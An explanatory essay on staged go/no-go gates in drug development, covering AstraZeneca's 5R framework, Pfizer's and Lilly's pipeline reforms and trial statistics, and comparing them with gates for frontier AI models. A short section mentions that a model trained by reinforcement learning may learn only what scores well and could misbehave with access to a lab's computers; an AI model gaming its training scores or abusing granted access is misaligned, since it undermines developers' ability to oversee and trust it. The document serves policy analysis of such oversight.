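# Staged go or no-go gates for AI development, and what drug companies' pipeline reforms show about them

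## How drug candidates and AI models move through development

A go or no-go gate is a point in a development project where someone looks at evidence named in advance and decides whether the project continues, waits, changes or stops. Drug companies have used gates for decades because most of the molecules they start with never become medicines and the last tests cost many times more than the early ones. Developers of frontier models, which are general-purpose AI models at or near the highest capability of their time, now make the same kind of decision about whether to keep training a model, whether to let their own staff use it and whether to offer it to the public.

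Around 2010, several large drug companies, including AstraZeneca, Pfizer and Eli Lilly, concluded that they were advancing too many weak projects too far through development. They changed what they counted and rewarded. AI labs have a much shorter record of stopping projects, and whether the drug companies' experience can help them depends a good deal on how drugs and AI models are developed.

### From target to approved drug

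A drug project starts with a target, usually a protein that researchers believe plays a part in a disease. Chemists then search for a molecule that acts on it. *What Do Oral Drugs Really Look Like?* (Brown, 2025) describes this search as a chain of small go or no-go decisions that runs from cheap tests to expensive ones. A team first checks in laboratory dishes whether the molecule acts on the target, dissolves and passes through membranes. If the results look manageable, the team pays for animal studies, which show how long the drug stays in the blood, whether it works in a model of the disease and at what dose it becomes toxic.

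The search ends with candidate nomination, when the company picks one molecule to prepare for human trials. A company may check the molecule against a written list of criteria, such as the safety margin, the expected human dose and the difficulty of manufacture. Brown notes that no standard list exists. Some firms accept risks that others would not, and the industry has many stories about chemists who pushed a molecule forward against everyone's advice.

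Trials in people follow, usually in the phases described in *Step 3*, a public guide to clinical research from the US Food and Drug Administration. In Phase I, researchers give the drug to 20 to 100 people, often healthy volunteers, to learn how much of it the body tolerates and what the immediate side effects are. In Phase II, they give it to as many as several hundred patients with the disease. The company usually gets its proof of concept in this phase, meaning the first evidence in patients that the drug does what it is meant to do, but the trials are too small to settle whether patients benefit. Phase III trials test whether they do, with 300 to 3,000 patients over one to four years. The company then applies for approval, normally with results from two large controlled trials, and continues to watch for rare side effects after the drug goes on sale.

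*Costs of Drug Development and Research and Development Intensity in the US* (Sertkaya, Beleche and colleagues, 2024) uses data for 2000 to 2018 to estimate what each stage costs and how many candidates pass it. The running total in the table adds up these stage costs.

| Stage | Months until the next step | Mean cost (2018 dollars) | Running total | Share that moves on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before human trials | 31.2 | $11.8 million | $11.8 million | 68.0% |
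| Phase I | 16.6 | $7.1 million | $18.9 million | 60.2% |
| Phase II | 27.2 | $21.0 million | $39.9 million | 35.9% |
| Phase III | 25.9 | $89.3 million | $129.2 million | 65.5% |
| FDA review | 16.2 | $2.6 million | $131.8 million | 88.3% |

The whole route takes just under ten years. The loss of projects between stages is called attrition, and it is heaviest in Phase II. The likelihood of approval is the share of drug candidates entering human trials that a regulator eventually approves. Multiplying the shares from Phase I onward puts it at 12.5%, or one candidate in eight. The FDA's guide gives similar shares for Phases I and II (about 70% and 33%), but its share for Phase III is only 25 to 30%, less than half the figure in the table, and it cites no source for that number. If the lower number were right, expensive failures would be even more common.

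A company that gives up on a drug after Phase I has spent about $19 million on it, compared with about $129 million after Phase III. For the cost of one failed Phase III programme, it could have taken four more candidates through Phase II. Sertkaya and colleagues estimate that the mean spending on a single approved drug, including studies after approval, is $172.7 million. Counting the drugs that failed along the way triples this to $515.8 million, and adding the cost of tying up capital for so long brings it to $879.3 million. By the end of a failed Phase III, hundreds or thousands of patients have also taken a drug that did not help them. The industry therefore advises companies to "fail early", and Brown says a company can count finding a fatal flaw in the laboratory as a win.

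### From pretraining to public release

Most labs develop frontier models in the same broad order, but the steps overlap and each lab divides them differently, so there is no standard equivalent of a drug's Phase I or Phase III.

During pretraining, the first stage, engineers train the model to predict the next piece of text in an enormous collection. This gives it broad knowledge and skill but no dependable habit of answering questions or refusing dangerous requests. At this point, developers want to know whether its abilities are growing as they forecast and whether a dangerous one has appeared sooner than expected. The next stage is reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks, a scoring system marks each attempt, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. The marks can come from automatic checks (such as whether a program runs), people or other models. Developers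 then need evidence beyond the scores to find out whether the model has learned what they wanted or only what scores well.

Internal use, by the lab's own staff and systems, often begins before training is over. Staff write code with an early version of the model, run experiments with it and may connect it to the lab's computers. The main safety concerns are what the model could do with that access if it misbehaved, and what a thief could do with the model. Next, the lab may give limited access to selected customers and outside testers, who try to provoke failures that staff did not anticipate. General release opens the model to anyone. Most labs keep their strongest models on their own servers and can restrict or withdraw them later, but a developer that publishes a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained system, cannot take them back. After release, the lab monitors for misuse,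 accidents and behaviour that its tests missed.

*Certified Safe* (2024) proposes government approval of frontier models at gates along this sequence, based mainly on how the United States certifies aircraft. A developer planning a training run above a set amount of computation would first need an authorisation. To get it, the developer would forecast how the model's abilities will develop and prove that security measures are in place. During training, the regulator would list the requirements for release, and the developer would plan an experiment to meet each one. The developer could release the finished model only if the experiments met the requirements, and conditions would continue to apply after release.

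The case for starting so early is partly that new abilities can appear in jumps nobody predicted, and partly that a model could be stolen. The proposal also describes its own weaknesses. A lab could skip the final gate by using a finished model internally. It is also hard to write a complete list of requirements and to design experiments that reliably show whether a model meets them. Drug companies know roughly what a Phase III trial has to look like, but no equivalent trial exists yet for many of the dangers that worry AI developers.

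### The parts of a gate

A usable gate has five parts: a question, relevant evidence, a threshold, someone who decides, and a rule for unclear evidence. The FDA's review before the first human trial has all five. The question is whether the trial would expose volunteers to unreasonable and significant risk. The company submits animal and toxicity data, manufacturing details, its trial plans and any earlier results in people. The threshold is a judgement against federal standards, not a single number. A team that includes a physician, a statistician, a pharmacologist and a chemist has 30 days to decide. If the application contains too little information about the risks, the FDA can place the trial on hold.

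The rule for unclear evidence is easy to leave out. Without it, projects tend to pass the gate by default, because missing data are treated as the absence of bad news and a team in a hurry has a reason not to look for problems. The FDA seldom has to put a trial on hold. More often, its reviewers send comments and the company improves the trial, so much of a gate's benefit can come without stopping any projects.

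A gate can also fail because its evidence is unrelated to the danger. In 1937 the control laboratory of S.E. Massengill, an American drug maker, cleared a liquid version of a common antibacterial drug after checking its flavour, appearance and fragrance. Nobody had tested it for toxicity. The liquid contained a poison used as antifreeze, and more than 100 people died. Congress gave the FDA power over new drugs the following year. *Certified Safe* retells the story as a warning for AI.

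Massengill's elixir was a wrong pass, a project that a gate let through and should have stopped. The opposite error is a wrong stop, a project that should have been let through. Scannell and Bosley (2016), in *When Quality Beats Quantity*, define the same two errors statistically, as false positives and false negatives. Each candidate has a score on the company's current test and a result on a later, more definitive measure, such as approval. A wrong pass scores above the current test's threshold but falls short on the later measure, while a wrong stop scores below the threshold but would have succeeded.

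If a company sets a stricter threshold on a test, it catches more bad drugs but also rejects more good ones. To reduce both errors at once, it needs a test with higher predictive validity, meaning one whose ranking of the candidates is closer to their ranking on the outcome that matters.

Wrong passes are also easier to find than wrong stops. By Sertkaya and colleagues' figures, about 34 of every 100 drugs that pass the gate after Phase II never reach an application. Most of those are wrong passes, though companies drop some sound drugs for commercial reasons. Nobody can count the wrong stops, because nobody ran Phase III trials on the drugs that stopped at Phase II. A company that judges its gates by visible mistakes will therefore notice when they were too lenient, but hardly ever when they were too strict. Even the wrong passes show up only years later, so the company needs something else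 to measure in the meantime.

### Managing by the number of molecules

In the 1990s and 2000s many large drug companies measured their pipelines by the number of candidates. If a known share of candidates survives each stage, a company that wants two new drugs a year can work backwards to the number it needs at every earlier stage. Mervis (2005), in *Productivity counts--but the definition is key*, reported that Robert Ruffolo, head of research at the American company Wyeth, set yearly targets of 12 compounds entering development, 8 entering human trials and 2 applications for approval. GEN's *Can Big Pharma Reverse the Trend?* (2006) instead lists 12 compounds entering Phase I, 8 entering Phase II and 3 entering Phase III, with a goal of two approvals a year. "Scientists hate this approach," Ruffolo told Mervis, but he added that Wyeth had met its targets every year since 2001.

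His arithmetic was slightly optimistic. In GEN's version, one compound in six gets from Phase I to approval, while later estimates by Sertkaya and colleagues imply one in eight. The bigger weakness is that a survival rate holds only if new candidates are as good as those used to calculate it. A team that has to deliver an eighth molecule by December can usually find one by lowering its standards, and the yearly count will look just as good. Stock analysts added to the pressure by rewarding large companies for the number of compounds in their pipelines. Within companies, research units earned credit and scientists earned bonuses for the number of candidates they delivered.

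The counts rose. Ruffolo said that Wyeth's compounds in development had increased by 400% in five years, and GlaxoSmithKline, a British competitor, went from 50 to 97 in four years, according to GEN. Across the industry, the number of compounds in Phase II doubled in a decade, from 600 to 1,200, while the number in Phase III stayed near 400. This pattern is consistent with a fall in the quality of candidates but does not prove it. The analyst who presented the figures attributed the pattern to novel kinds of drugs that needed longer trials, and GEN suggested that companies might have become stricter about what they let into Phase III.

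AstraZeneca, which later gave up its volume targets, reviewed its own projects from 2005 to 2010. The review found that teams often advanced compounds because the company judged teams by how many they had in active testing, according to *At AstraZeneca, Occasion for Introspection* (Krol, 2014). Some teams padded the count with back-up molecules that barely differed from the lead drug. One project had seven of these, and all seven failed because of the same toxicity finding.

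It never became clear whether Ruffolo's strategy worked at Wyeth. When he announced his retirement in 2008, the trade magazine Contract Pharma judged its value uncertain, partly because drug research takes so long, and noted a run of setbacks with new products. Wyeth had been using an annual target to direct research whose results take about ten years to arrive.

Meanwhile, the whole industry was getting less for its money. Scannell, in *Eroom's Law and the decline in the productivity of biopharmaceutical R&D*, estimates that the number of new drugs approved per billion inflation-adjusted dollars of research spending fell roughly a hundredfold between 1950 and 2010, with the cost per drug doubling about every nine years. "Eroom" is "Moore" spelled backwards, after Moore's law, the long steady improvement of computer chips. Approvals stayed between 20 and 30 a year while spending climbed.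 Since about 2010 they have roughly doubled, and productivity has recovered modestly, partly because of drugs for rarer diseases with fewer patients each. Volume targets cannot be the main cause of the decline, because it began forty years before they became fashionable. But they did not visibly reverse it, and by 2010 some of the companies that had relied on them were ready to try stopping projects earlier, on better evidence.

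## AstraZeneca's five-part test for drug projects

In 2007 AstraZeneca put a record 36 drug candidates into Phase I, up from 22 the year before. Pharmafocus reported that better safety screening had helped. In 2000 the company had abandoned about 40% of its candidates before human trials, usually over possible safety problems, but by 2007 that share had fallen to 12%.

Menelas Pangalos, who came from Pfizer in 2010 to run AstraZeneca's early research, compared the company with its competitors. It ranked second in the industry by the number of candidates it put into trials but second from last by the number of drugs it launched, he said in a 2018 interview, IDEA Collider's *Mene Pangalos, AstraZeneca*.

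To find out why, the company reviewed 142 small-molecule projects from 2005 to 2010. (Small molecules are drugs that chemists can synthesise, unlike antibodies and other large proteins.) It finished the review in 2011 and published it in 2014.

### Where the projects failed

By the end of the period AstraZeneca had closed about two-thirds of the 142 projects. BioPharma Dive lists the share of drugs that passed each phase, next to the industry average.

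| Phase | AstraZeneca | Industry |
|---|---|---|
| Phase I | 59% | 48% |
| Phase II | 15% | 29% |
| Phase III | 60% | 67% |

Multiplying the three rates gives AstraZeneca about 5 successes for every 100 drugs entering Phase I, compared with 9 for the industry. AstraZeneca's high pass rate in Phase I was part of the problem. Of those 100 drugs, 59 would have entered Phase II and 50 would have failed there, compared with 48 and 34 at an average company.

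Safety problems ended more than half of the closed projects. They caused 62% of the failures in Phase I, 35% in Phase IIa (the first, smaller trials in patients) and 12% in Phase IIb (the larger trials that follow). Lack of efficacy was the main cause in Phase II as a whole, at 65% of failures. It is normal for safety problems to end projects early, but a third of the Phase IIa failures is a lot, because by then the company has already paid for toxicity studies and a Phase I trial. These figures suggest that the fall from 40% to 12%, which AstraZeneca had taken as a sign of safer candidates, may partly have meant that the gate before human trials had become easier to pass.

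The projects that failed for lack of efficacy often had a weak scientific case from the start. Krol reports that in 40% of them, the team said it had lacked clear data linking the target to the disease, or a well-validated animal model. Even in Phase IIb, more than 40% of teams had low confidence in their target. By the time of the review, only 27% of Phase II projects had failed when human genetics linked the target to the disease. Only 18% had failed when the team went into Phase IIb with a biomarker for efficacy, which is something measurable in the body that shows whether the drug is working.

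Those last two percentages make the projects look somewhat more successful than they were, because projects still running were counted as not having failed. *Improve R&D Pipeline in Big Pharma With the 5R Framework* (Tsui, 2014) reports that some of the evidence also came from interviews with the people involved. People who know that a drug failed may remember having more doubts about it than they had at the time.

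### The five questions

AstraZeneca drew five questions from the review to ask of every project, which it calls the 5R framework. Does the project have the right target, tissue, safety, patients and commercial potential? Pangalos admits that the questions are obvious, but says it was difficult to get a large company to insist on the answers.

To pass the **right target** test, a team has to show that the target plays a real part in the disease, ideally with human genetic evidence, and run experiments that could prove the idea wrong. For example, other researchers had reported that blocking MTH1, an enzyme that cleans up damaged building blocks of DNA, killed cancer cells. AstraZeneca's chemists made several potent and selective blockers, but the cancer cells survived, so the idea failed in the laboratory without involving any patients.

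A drug can fail even when the evidence for its target is good. CCR5 is a receptor on immune cells, and people with a gene variant that disables it get rheumatoid arthritis less often. A drug that blocks CCR5 also suppressed arthritis in rhesus monkeys. But AstraZeneca's CCR5 blocker, AZD5672, failed in patients, and so did a rival drug. Both would probably have passed the target question in AstraZeneca's test.

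The **right tissue** test requires the team to show that the drug reaches the organ where it has to work, and that it acts on the target strongly enough and for long enough. For a cancer drug that blocks an enzyme, this might mean finding out whether 50% inhibition is enough or whether the tumour shrinks only at 80% over a full day. The team also needs a way to measure the same thing in people. Pangalos told IDEA Collider that when he arrived, he would ask about drugs that had failed in Phase II, for instance whether a schizophrenia drug had got into the brain, and the answer was "we have no idea". A project like that would now stop before Phase II, because if it failed, the team could not tell whether the molecule was bad or the theory of the disease was wrong.

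**Right safety** requires evidence of a clear margin between the dose that works and the dose that harms, tested as far as possible in human cells and tissues before the first trial. The old incentives had led teams to work around this requirement. When a drug showed signs of toxicity, they lowered the dose until the signs disappeared, but by then the drug had normally stopped working too, as Pangalos explained in BiotechDispatch's *'Growing' the company rather than 'protecting' it*. Few teams measured the drug's action on its target, so the loss of effect could go unnoticed. The safety requirement would also have stopped most of the seven near-identical back-ups, since each would have needed its own evidence that it did not share the others' toxicity.

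**Right patient.** The team identifies the people in whom the drug is most likely to work and tests it in them first. AstraZeneca had tended to do the reverse, with commercial staff pushing for larger groups of patients as a drug moved through trials. Pangalos's comment was that "100% of nothing is not a very big number". The commercial staff grew more confident as the sales forecast rose, while the scientists grew less confident.

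Mepolizumab, an asthma drug from GlaxoSmithKline, shows how the choice of patients can change a trial's result. The drug lowers the number of eosinophils, a type of white blood cell. Early trials in ordinary asthma patients found little benefit, but a later trial found that it reduced attacks in people with severe asthma and signs of eosinophil inflammation. Asking which patients the drug suits would have stopped the early trials but kept the drug. AstraZeneca similarly wrote off the cancer drug olaparib, then revived it for patients with a particular mutation.

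The company's later figures show a similar pattern. Senchaudhuri's *Maximizing Preclinical Knowledge for Optimal R&D* reports that projects that selected their patients in advance succeeded 62% of the time, compared with 44% for the rest. Some of that gap may come from the diseases involved, since patients are easier to select when the biology is already well understood.

**Right commercial potential** requires the team to explain why a patient would take the drug, why a doctor would prescribe it and why an insurer or health service would pay for it, given the treatments likely to exist when it reaches the market ten or more years later. This is different from a sales forecast. The requirement should stop drugs that offer little over an existing product, including one of the company's own, and keep teams from moving a drug into a disease with a bigger market because the forecast looks better.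 Pangalos said in pharmaphorum's *AstraZeneca now led by science, not commercial milestones, says R&D head* that he had seen many companies do this and end up with the wrong dosing schedule or the wrong patients.

A reviewer of the 2014 paper suggested a sixth R, the right culture. Pangalos describes the old culture as "milestone seeking" and the new one as "truth seeking". A milestone-seeking team runs tests to get its project to the next stage rather than to find out whether the project works, so it may learn less from the same trial than a truth-seeking team would. For example, it has little reason to measure whether a drug reached the brain, because a clear "no" would end the project and a missing answer would not.

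### What changed in 2011

AstraZeneca began using the framework in 2011 and stopped managing its scientists by the number of candidates they produced. That number fell, with Senchaudhuri counting 287 programmes for 2005 to 2010 and 76 for 2012 to 2016. Back-ups dropped from 28% of the portfolio to under 7%. (Pangalos has put the earlier share at about half of the molecules in trials.) The company also cut its large automated searches for promising molecules in huge collections of chemicals from 45 a year to 20.

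To nominate a candidate drug, teams had previously needed only a molecule that met minimal standards, but now they had to cover all five questions and bring a development plan up to proof of concept. A project could still go forward with a gap if the team identified it and tested it first. If the safe dose was in doubt, for example, the first human trial had to establish whether patients could tolerate enough of the drug for it to act on its target. Pangalos calls this the "killer experiment". In the first few years teams kept bringing projects that fell short, and they changed their behaviour after he had turned them down once or twice.

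The company still kept counts, including how many trials showed a drug acting on its target and how many gave proof of concept. Pangalos says that he used three-year averages so that nobody felt pressed to produce a number by December, and that he did not tie rewards to everything he measured. Rewards shifted towards good decisions, including good decisions to stop, and later successes.

Other things changed at the same time. Pascal Soriot became chief executive in 2012, and the company concentrated on cancer, respiratory disease, and heart, kidney and metabolic disease. Pangalos's organisation shrank from about 5,000 people to 2,500 by 2018.

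### Go, consider or stop

The five questions cover what evidence a team should bring, but not how good a trial result has to be. Since 2013 AstraZeneca has used a numerical rule for that in its early trials. *Decision‐making in early clinical drug development* (Frewer, Mitchell and colleagues, 2016) describes the method, which has three outcomes: go, consider and stop.

Before the trial, the team chooses two effect sizes. The target value is the performance the company wants from the drug, and the lower reference value is the minimum it would accept. The team has to justify both with evidence, and a governance committee approves them before anyone sees a result. *Decision Making in Early Clinical Development* (Frewer, 2018) gives the usual limits on error. If the drug is only as good as the minimum, the chance of a go (a wrong pass) should be no more than 20%. If it is as good as the target,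 the chance of a stop (a wrong stop) should be no more than 10%.

After the trial, a statistician works out the range of true effects compatible with the data and looks at its 20th percentile (a cautious estimate) and its 90th (an optimistic one).

- The result is a go if the cautious estimate is above the minimum and the hopeful estimate is above the target.
- It is a consider if the hopeful estimate is above the target but the cautious one is not above the minimum.
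- It is a stop if even the hopeful estimate does not exceed the target.

Suppose a company tests a cancer drug by counting the patients whose tumours shrink by a set amount. The minimum is 10% of patients and the target is 25%. Frewer gives the chance of each outcome for trials of different sizes, and we can work out from his percentages how many patients must respond for each outcome.

| Patients in trial | Go | Consider | Stop | If the true rate is 25% | If the true rate is 10% |
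|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 3 or more respond | 1 or 2 respond | None respond | 61% go, 36% consider, 3% stop | 11% go, 61% consider, 28% stop |
| 25 | 5 or more respond | 4 respond | 3 or fewer respond | 79% go, 12% consider, 10% stop | 10% go, 14% consider, 76% stop |

In the larger trial, five responses out of 25 are a go, although 20% is below the target, because a drug with a true response rate of 10% would produce five or more only about one time in ten. Three responses are a stop, although 12% is above the minimum, because a drug with a true rate of 25% would produce three or fewer only about one time in ten. With four responses, either rate remains plausible.

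The smaller trial costs less, but if the drug is poor, the most likely result is a "consider", which leaves the decision unclear. AstraZeneca regards a design as unacceptable if the chance of a consider is 30% or more, so it would reject the 12-patient trial before treating anyone. The team also decides in advance how to resolve an unclear result, for instance with a second measure of benefit or data on a competitor's similar drug. A company may also be more willing to drop a drug with an unclear result if it has many other good candidates.

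It makes sense at this stage for the company to accept twice as much risk of a wrong pass as of a wrong stop, even though it is trying to stop weak projects earlier. A later trial can still catch a bad drug, but nobody is likely to return to a good drug that the company has dropped.

In another of Frewer's examples, a cancer trial measures how long patients live before their disease gets worse. Adding an early look at the data, with the option to end the trial there, stops 69% of useless drugs at that point. It also raises the overall chance of stopping a drug that meets the target from 10% to about 15%.

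The rule controls only errors that come from chance. If tumour shrinkage is a poor guide to whether patients live longer, a team can follow the rule perfectly and still send the wrong drug to Phase III. A team could also make a go decision easier to reach by arguing for a low minimum, so the rule's strictness depends largely on how closely the committee questions the numbers when it approves them.

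### From 4% to 19%

In 2018 AstraZeneca published a follow-up. Its success rate from candidate nomination to the end of Phase III had risen from 4% in 2005–2010 to 19% in 2012–2016, while the industry average fell from 6% to 4%, according to Endpoints News' *AstraZeneca's outgoing R&D chief Mene Pangalos reflects on a 14-year R&D turnaround*. As noted above, the two periods covered 287 and 76 programmes, respectively.

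The 19% must combine the pass rates of different drugs that were at different stages during the second period. It cannot mean that 19% of 76 drugs reached the end of Phase III, because the period lasted five years and Phases I to III take almost six on average, by the estimates of Sertkaya and colleagues. A drug that finished Phase III in 2014 would typically have entered Phase I around 2008, when AstraZeneca still prioritized volume. Better candidate nomination cannot explain that drug's success, although better decisions later in its development might.

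The combined figure is also sensitive to a handful of results. If ten drugs had finished Phase III and eight had succeeded, the failure of one of those eight would have lowered the overall rate from 19% to below 17%. Most of the improvement would remain, but this sensitivity is a reason not to treat 19% as a precise measure of how good the new gates were.

The figure also can't show which of the changes mattered. *Six decades of evidence*, a 2026 contribution to a debate about animal testing, notes that AstraZeneca changed its target validation, dose modelling, biomarkers, patient selection and safety tests together. The company also moved into fewer disease areas. BioCentury's *R is for readout* (2018) argued that the results gave little evidence of how the framework would perform on new biology, because they came from well-established targets and conventional kinds of drug.

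Later sources add little evidence. AstraZeneca (2021) still cited the rise in its success rate from 4% to 19% in a January 2021 brochure. The Royal Society, in a biography of Pangalos, credits him with helping to improve productivity more than sixfold, but gives no method or dates. If that refers to the same measure, the success rate would be above 24%.

Even with a 19% success rate, about four out of five candidates fail, as Pangalos points out. In 2018 the main reason was still lack of efficacy in Phase II, which he took as a sign that the company did not understand its targets well enough. Lanicemine, an antidepressant meant to work like ketamine with fewer side effects, did no better than placebo in a trial of patients whom other drugs had not helped. AZD7624, an inhaled drug for chronic lung disease, had reduced inflammation in healthy volunteers, so the company knew that it acted on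 its target, but it did not prevent flare-ups in patients.

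## Pfizer and Lilly: earlier and cheaper tests in patients

Pfizer, Pangalos's former employer, also reviewed its failures. The review, which Morgan and colleagues published in 2012, covered 44 drug programmes that had reached a Phase II decision between 2005 and 2009. Most of the drugs that failed did so because they did not help patients, which is normal for Phase II. But *Challenges of Psychiatry Drug Development and the Role of Human Pharmacology Models* (Zhu, 2021) reports that in 43% of cases Pfizer could not tell whether the trial had properly tested the idea behind the drug.

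### What a trial needs before its failure means anything

The reviewers set out three conditions, which they called the "three pillars of survival":

1. Enough of the drug reaches the part of the body where it has to act, and it stays there for long enough.
2. The drug binds to its target there.
3. The binding changes what the target does, so that the expected biological effect follows.

AstraZeneca's "right tissue" question covers much the same conditions. Zhu, of the drug company Astellas, explains how a team could check them for a drug meant to improve thinking and memory in people with schizophrenia. Researchers can't sample a patient's brain, so they measure the drug in spinal fluid, which they can collect safely even from healthy volunteers. A scan with a radioactive tracer then shows how much of the target the drug occupies. To check the third condition, the team gives patients the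 drug or a placebo for 10 to 14 days and compares their brain waves and their scores on cognitive tests. Zhu advises teams to decide before this study how large an effect would count as positive.

If a trial fails without these checks, the company can't tell whether the molecule was bad or its theory of the disease was wrong, as AstraZeneca found. It has then paid for a Phase II trial and learned almost nothing about the theory. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a team gives its theory a 50% chance of being right. The trial succeeds 80% of the time if the theory is right and the drug acts on its target as planned, and 5% of the time otherwise, by luck. If the team knows that the drug acted on its target, a failed trial lowers the chance that the theory is right from 50% to about 17%. If there was only a 25% chance that the drug acted on its target, the same failure lowers it to about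 45%.

Pfizer's programmes did much better when they met all three conditions. The last row of the table is the total minus the two groups that Zhu describes.

| Evidence for the three conditions | Programmes | Advanced to Phase III |
|---|---|---|
| All three shown | 14 | 8 |
| None, or only partial evidence | 12 | 0 |
| Remaining programmes | 18 | 2 |

If the conditions made no difference, all eight successes in the first two rows would fall in the top row only about once in 500 times. But success here means that Pfizer decided to start Phase III, not that the drug was approved. Managers who like good evidence will advance the projects that have it, whether or not the drugs are better. This kind of evidence is also easier to gather when scientists already understand the target, and drugs aimed at such targets may have better prospects anyway.

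The same problem affects a larger comparison cited in *Pharmacodynamic Biomarkers for Emerging LRRK2 Therapeutics* (Kelly and West, 2020). Among 1,079 cancer drugs, those developed with biomarkers succeeded 24% of the time, compared with 6% for the others. Kelly and West also write that nearly all of Pfizer's terminated programmes had failed to test their mechanism adequately. That goes further than the 43% above. In the table, 28 of the 34 programmes that did not advance lacked at least some of the evidence, but a trial can lack some evidence and still be informative.

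A drug can meet the conditions and still not work. Six of the 14 programmes in the top row did not advance, and AstraZeneca's AZD7624 later reduced inflammation as intended but did not prevent flare-ups. The conditions are most useful for making failures easier to interpret.

### Signs of clinical activity

Pfizer later added a further step to the three conditions, which stop at the drug's effect on its target. It looks for what it calls "signs of clinical activity", early indications in a fairly small number of patients that the disease itself is responding. With a diabetes drug, for example, a team could look for a fall in blood sugar within weeks, long before any trial could show fewer heart attacks. If the team sees no response, it can stop before paying for a full Phase II programme. If it sees one, it has a better basis for choosing the dose and the patients for the next trial.

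Pfizer credits this approach with much of its recovery. Fernando, Menon and colleagues (2022), in *Achieving end-to-end success in the clinic*, report that the share of Pfizer's drugs that got from first human trial to approval rose from 2% in 2010 to 21% in 2020, compared with an average of 11% for its peers. They cite better use of data in decisions as a key reason.

Most of the later part of that rise came from Phase II. The 2015 figures are from Fierce Biotech's *Pfizer reports big jump in clinical trial success rate*, and the 2020 figures are from Pfizer (2021).

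| | Through 2015 | Through 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Phase I | 48% | 48% |
| Phase II | 15% | 52% |
| Phase III | 70% | 85% |
| Overall | 5% | 21% |

The overall rate would have reached about 17% if Phase II alone had improved, and 6% if Phase III alone had improved.

Stopping a weak drug sooner cannot raise the share of drugs that succeed, because a drug that fails in Phase I lowers the overall success rate just as much as one that fails in Phase III, although it costs far less. The rise in Pfizer's overall rate is therefore not proof that the company got better at stopping weak drugs. If Pfizer had only moved its failures earlier, its Phase I rate would have fallen as its Phase II rate rose, but the Phase I rate stayed at 48%. For the overall rate to rise, the company must have started with better drugs, tested them at better doses or in more suitable patients, moved into easier diseases or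 had better luck. Early signs of activity can help with choosing doses and patients. Stricter selection before the first human trial would also help, since the rate excludes projects stopped before then.

Many other changes could have contributed. Mullard, a journalist who interviewed Pfizer's chief scientist Mikael Dolsten, writes that the company focused on five therapeutic areas, halved the number of candidates in human trials and moved beyond small molecules. It also left neuroscience, which Fierce Biotech notes would have affected the numbers. Leaving neuroscience probably explains only a little, though. Zhu cites an industry analysis in which psychiatric drugs passed Phase II 24% of the time, compared with 30.7% for all drugs. If a fifth of a company's Phase II drugs were psychiatric and it dropped them all, a 30.7% pass rate would rise to about 32%.

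Since the pandemic, Pfizer has combined its early tests with an approach called "lightspeed", which partly conflicts with them. Pfizer's *Breaking Industry Standards with Lightspeed* describes testing several versions of a product in parallel and sometimes building manufacturing capacity before the trial results arrive. Gates delay large spending until the evidence is in, but under lightspeed the company spends some of that money early to save time, which can be worth it in an emergency or when a drug looks very likely to work. The median time from first human trial to approval fell from nine years in 2019 to about five in 2022, but was back up to seven by 2025.

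### How the counting window moves the success rate

Pfizer's success rate was 9% through 2019 and 21% through 2020. No company's research can improve that much in a year, so the way Pfizer calculates the figure matters.

Pfizer calculates its overall success rate by multiplying separate rates for each phase, rather than by following a group of drugs from their first trial to approval. The Phase I rate uses the latest three years of data, and the rates for Phase II, Phase III and regulatory review use the latest five. Each year, new data replace the oldest year's in every phase, and the resulting changes compound in the overall rate.

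Here is how that could happen at an imaginary company that makes ten Phase I, ten Phase II and four Phase III decisions a year.

| | Old window | Successes in the year that leaves | Successes in the year that enters | New window |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phase I (three years) | 11 of 30 | 2 | 5 | 14 of 30 |
| Phase II (five years) | 20 of 50 | 1 | 7 | 26 of 50 |
| Phase III (five years) | 15 of 20 | 2 | 4 | 17 of 20 |
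| Overall | 11% | | | 21% |

The overall rate nearly doubles because one good year has replaced one bad year in the calculation, even though four-fifths of the Phase II and Phase III decisions are the same as before.

Pfizer's published figures fit this explanation rather well. The recent figures come from Pfizer (2024) and Pfizer's *2025 Impact Report*. The middle column shows which years the five-year window covers.

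| Figure for | Years counted for Phases II and III | Overall success rate |
|---|---|---|
| 2015 | 2011–2015 | 5% |
| 2019 | 2015–2019 | 9% |
| 2020 | 2016–2020 | 21% |
| 2021 | 2017–2021 | 21% |
| 2022 | 2018–2022 | 18% |
| 2023 | 2019–2023 | 17% |
| 2024 | 2020–2024 | 21% |
| 2025 | 2021–2025 | 8% |

Every window that includes 2020 gives a rate between 17% and 21%. The windows just before and after these give 9% and 8%. So 2020 may have been an exceptionally good year that raised the average of every window it was in, 2025 may have been an exceptionally bad year, or both. The yearly counts would show which. Without them, the safest conclusion is that neither 21% nor 8% describes Pfizer's normal performance.

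Pfizer has continued to present the rate as a success. It described the 21% for 2024 as nearly 12 times its 2010 performance. A year later it wrote that it had "achieved an end-to-end success rate of 8%", without explaining the drop. Even 8% is about four times the 2010 level. But companies tend to reform their research after an unusually bad run, and a rate as low as 2% was likely to recover somewhat whatever Pfizer did.

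Comparisons with other companies have their own problems. Pfizer's data for the 21% ran to the end of 2020, but the industry average used data only to the end of 2019 and included Pfizer among its 12 companies. *Benchmarking R&D success rates of leading pharmaceutical companies* (Schuhmacher, Hinder and colleagues, 2025) avoids the bias in phase-by-phase rates by comparing the number of drugs that enter Phase I with the number the FDA approves.

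### Lilly's case for failing sooner

Lilly focused on cost. *Changing R&D models in research-based pharmaceutical companies* (Schuhmacher, Gassmann and Hinder, 2016) summarises a model, published by Paul and colleagues in 2010, of what it takes to produce one new drug. In the model, out of 100 discovery projects, 51 produce a molecule worth developing, 35 reach human trials, between four and five reach an application for approval and about four are approved. The process takes around 14 years.

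In the model, a company spends $873 million per approved drug, including money spent on drugs that fail. Discovery and preclinical work account for $281 million of this, human trials for $548 million and the final application for $44 million. The cost of tying up money for so long brings the total to $1.778 billion and makes up more than half of it.

Of the inputs, the success rates in Phases II and III affected the result most. Sertkaya and colleagues' estimates of the cost of each stage show why. By these estimates, one approved drug costs about $454 million, excluding the cost of capital and any studies after approval. The table shows how much a company would save per approved drug by raising one success rate by a quarter or cutting one stage's cost by a fifth.

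| Change | Saving per approved drug |
|---|---|
| Phase III success rises from 65.5% to 81.9% | $90 million |
| Phase II success rises from 35.9% to 44.9% | $59 million |
| Phase III trials cost a fifth less | $31 million |
| Work before human trials costs a fifth less | $28 million |
| Phase II trials cost a fifth less | $20 million |
| Phase I trials cost a fifth less | $11 million |

A higher success rate late in development means the company needs fewer candidates at every earlier stage, which saves money at each of them, while cheaper trials save money only at their own stage.

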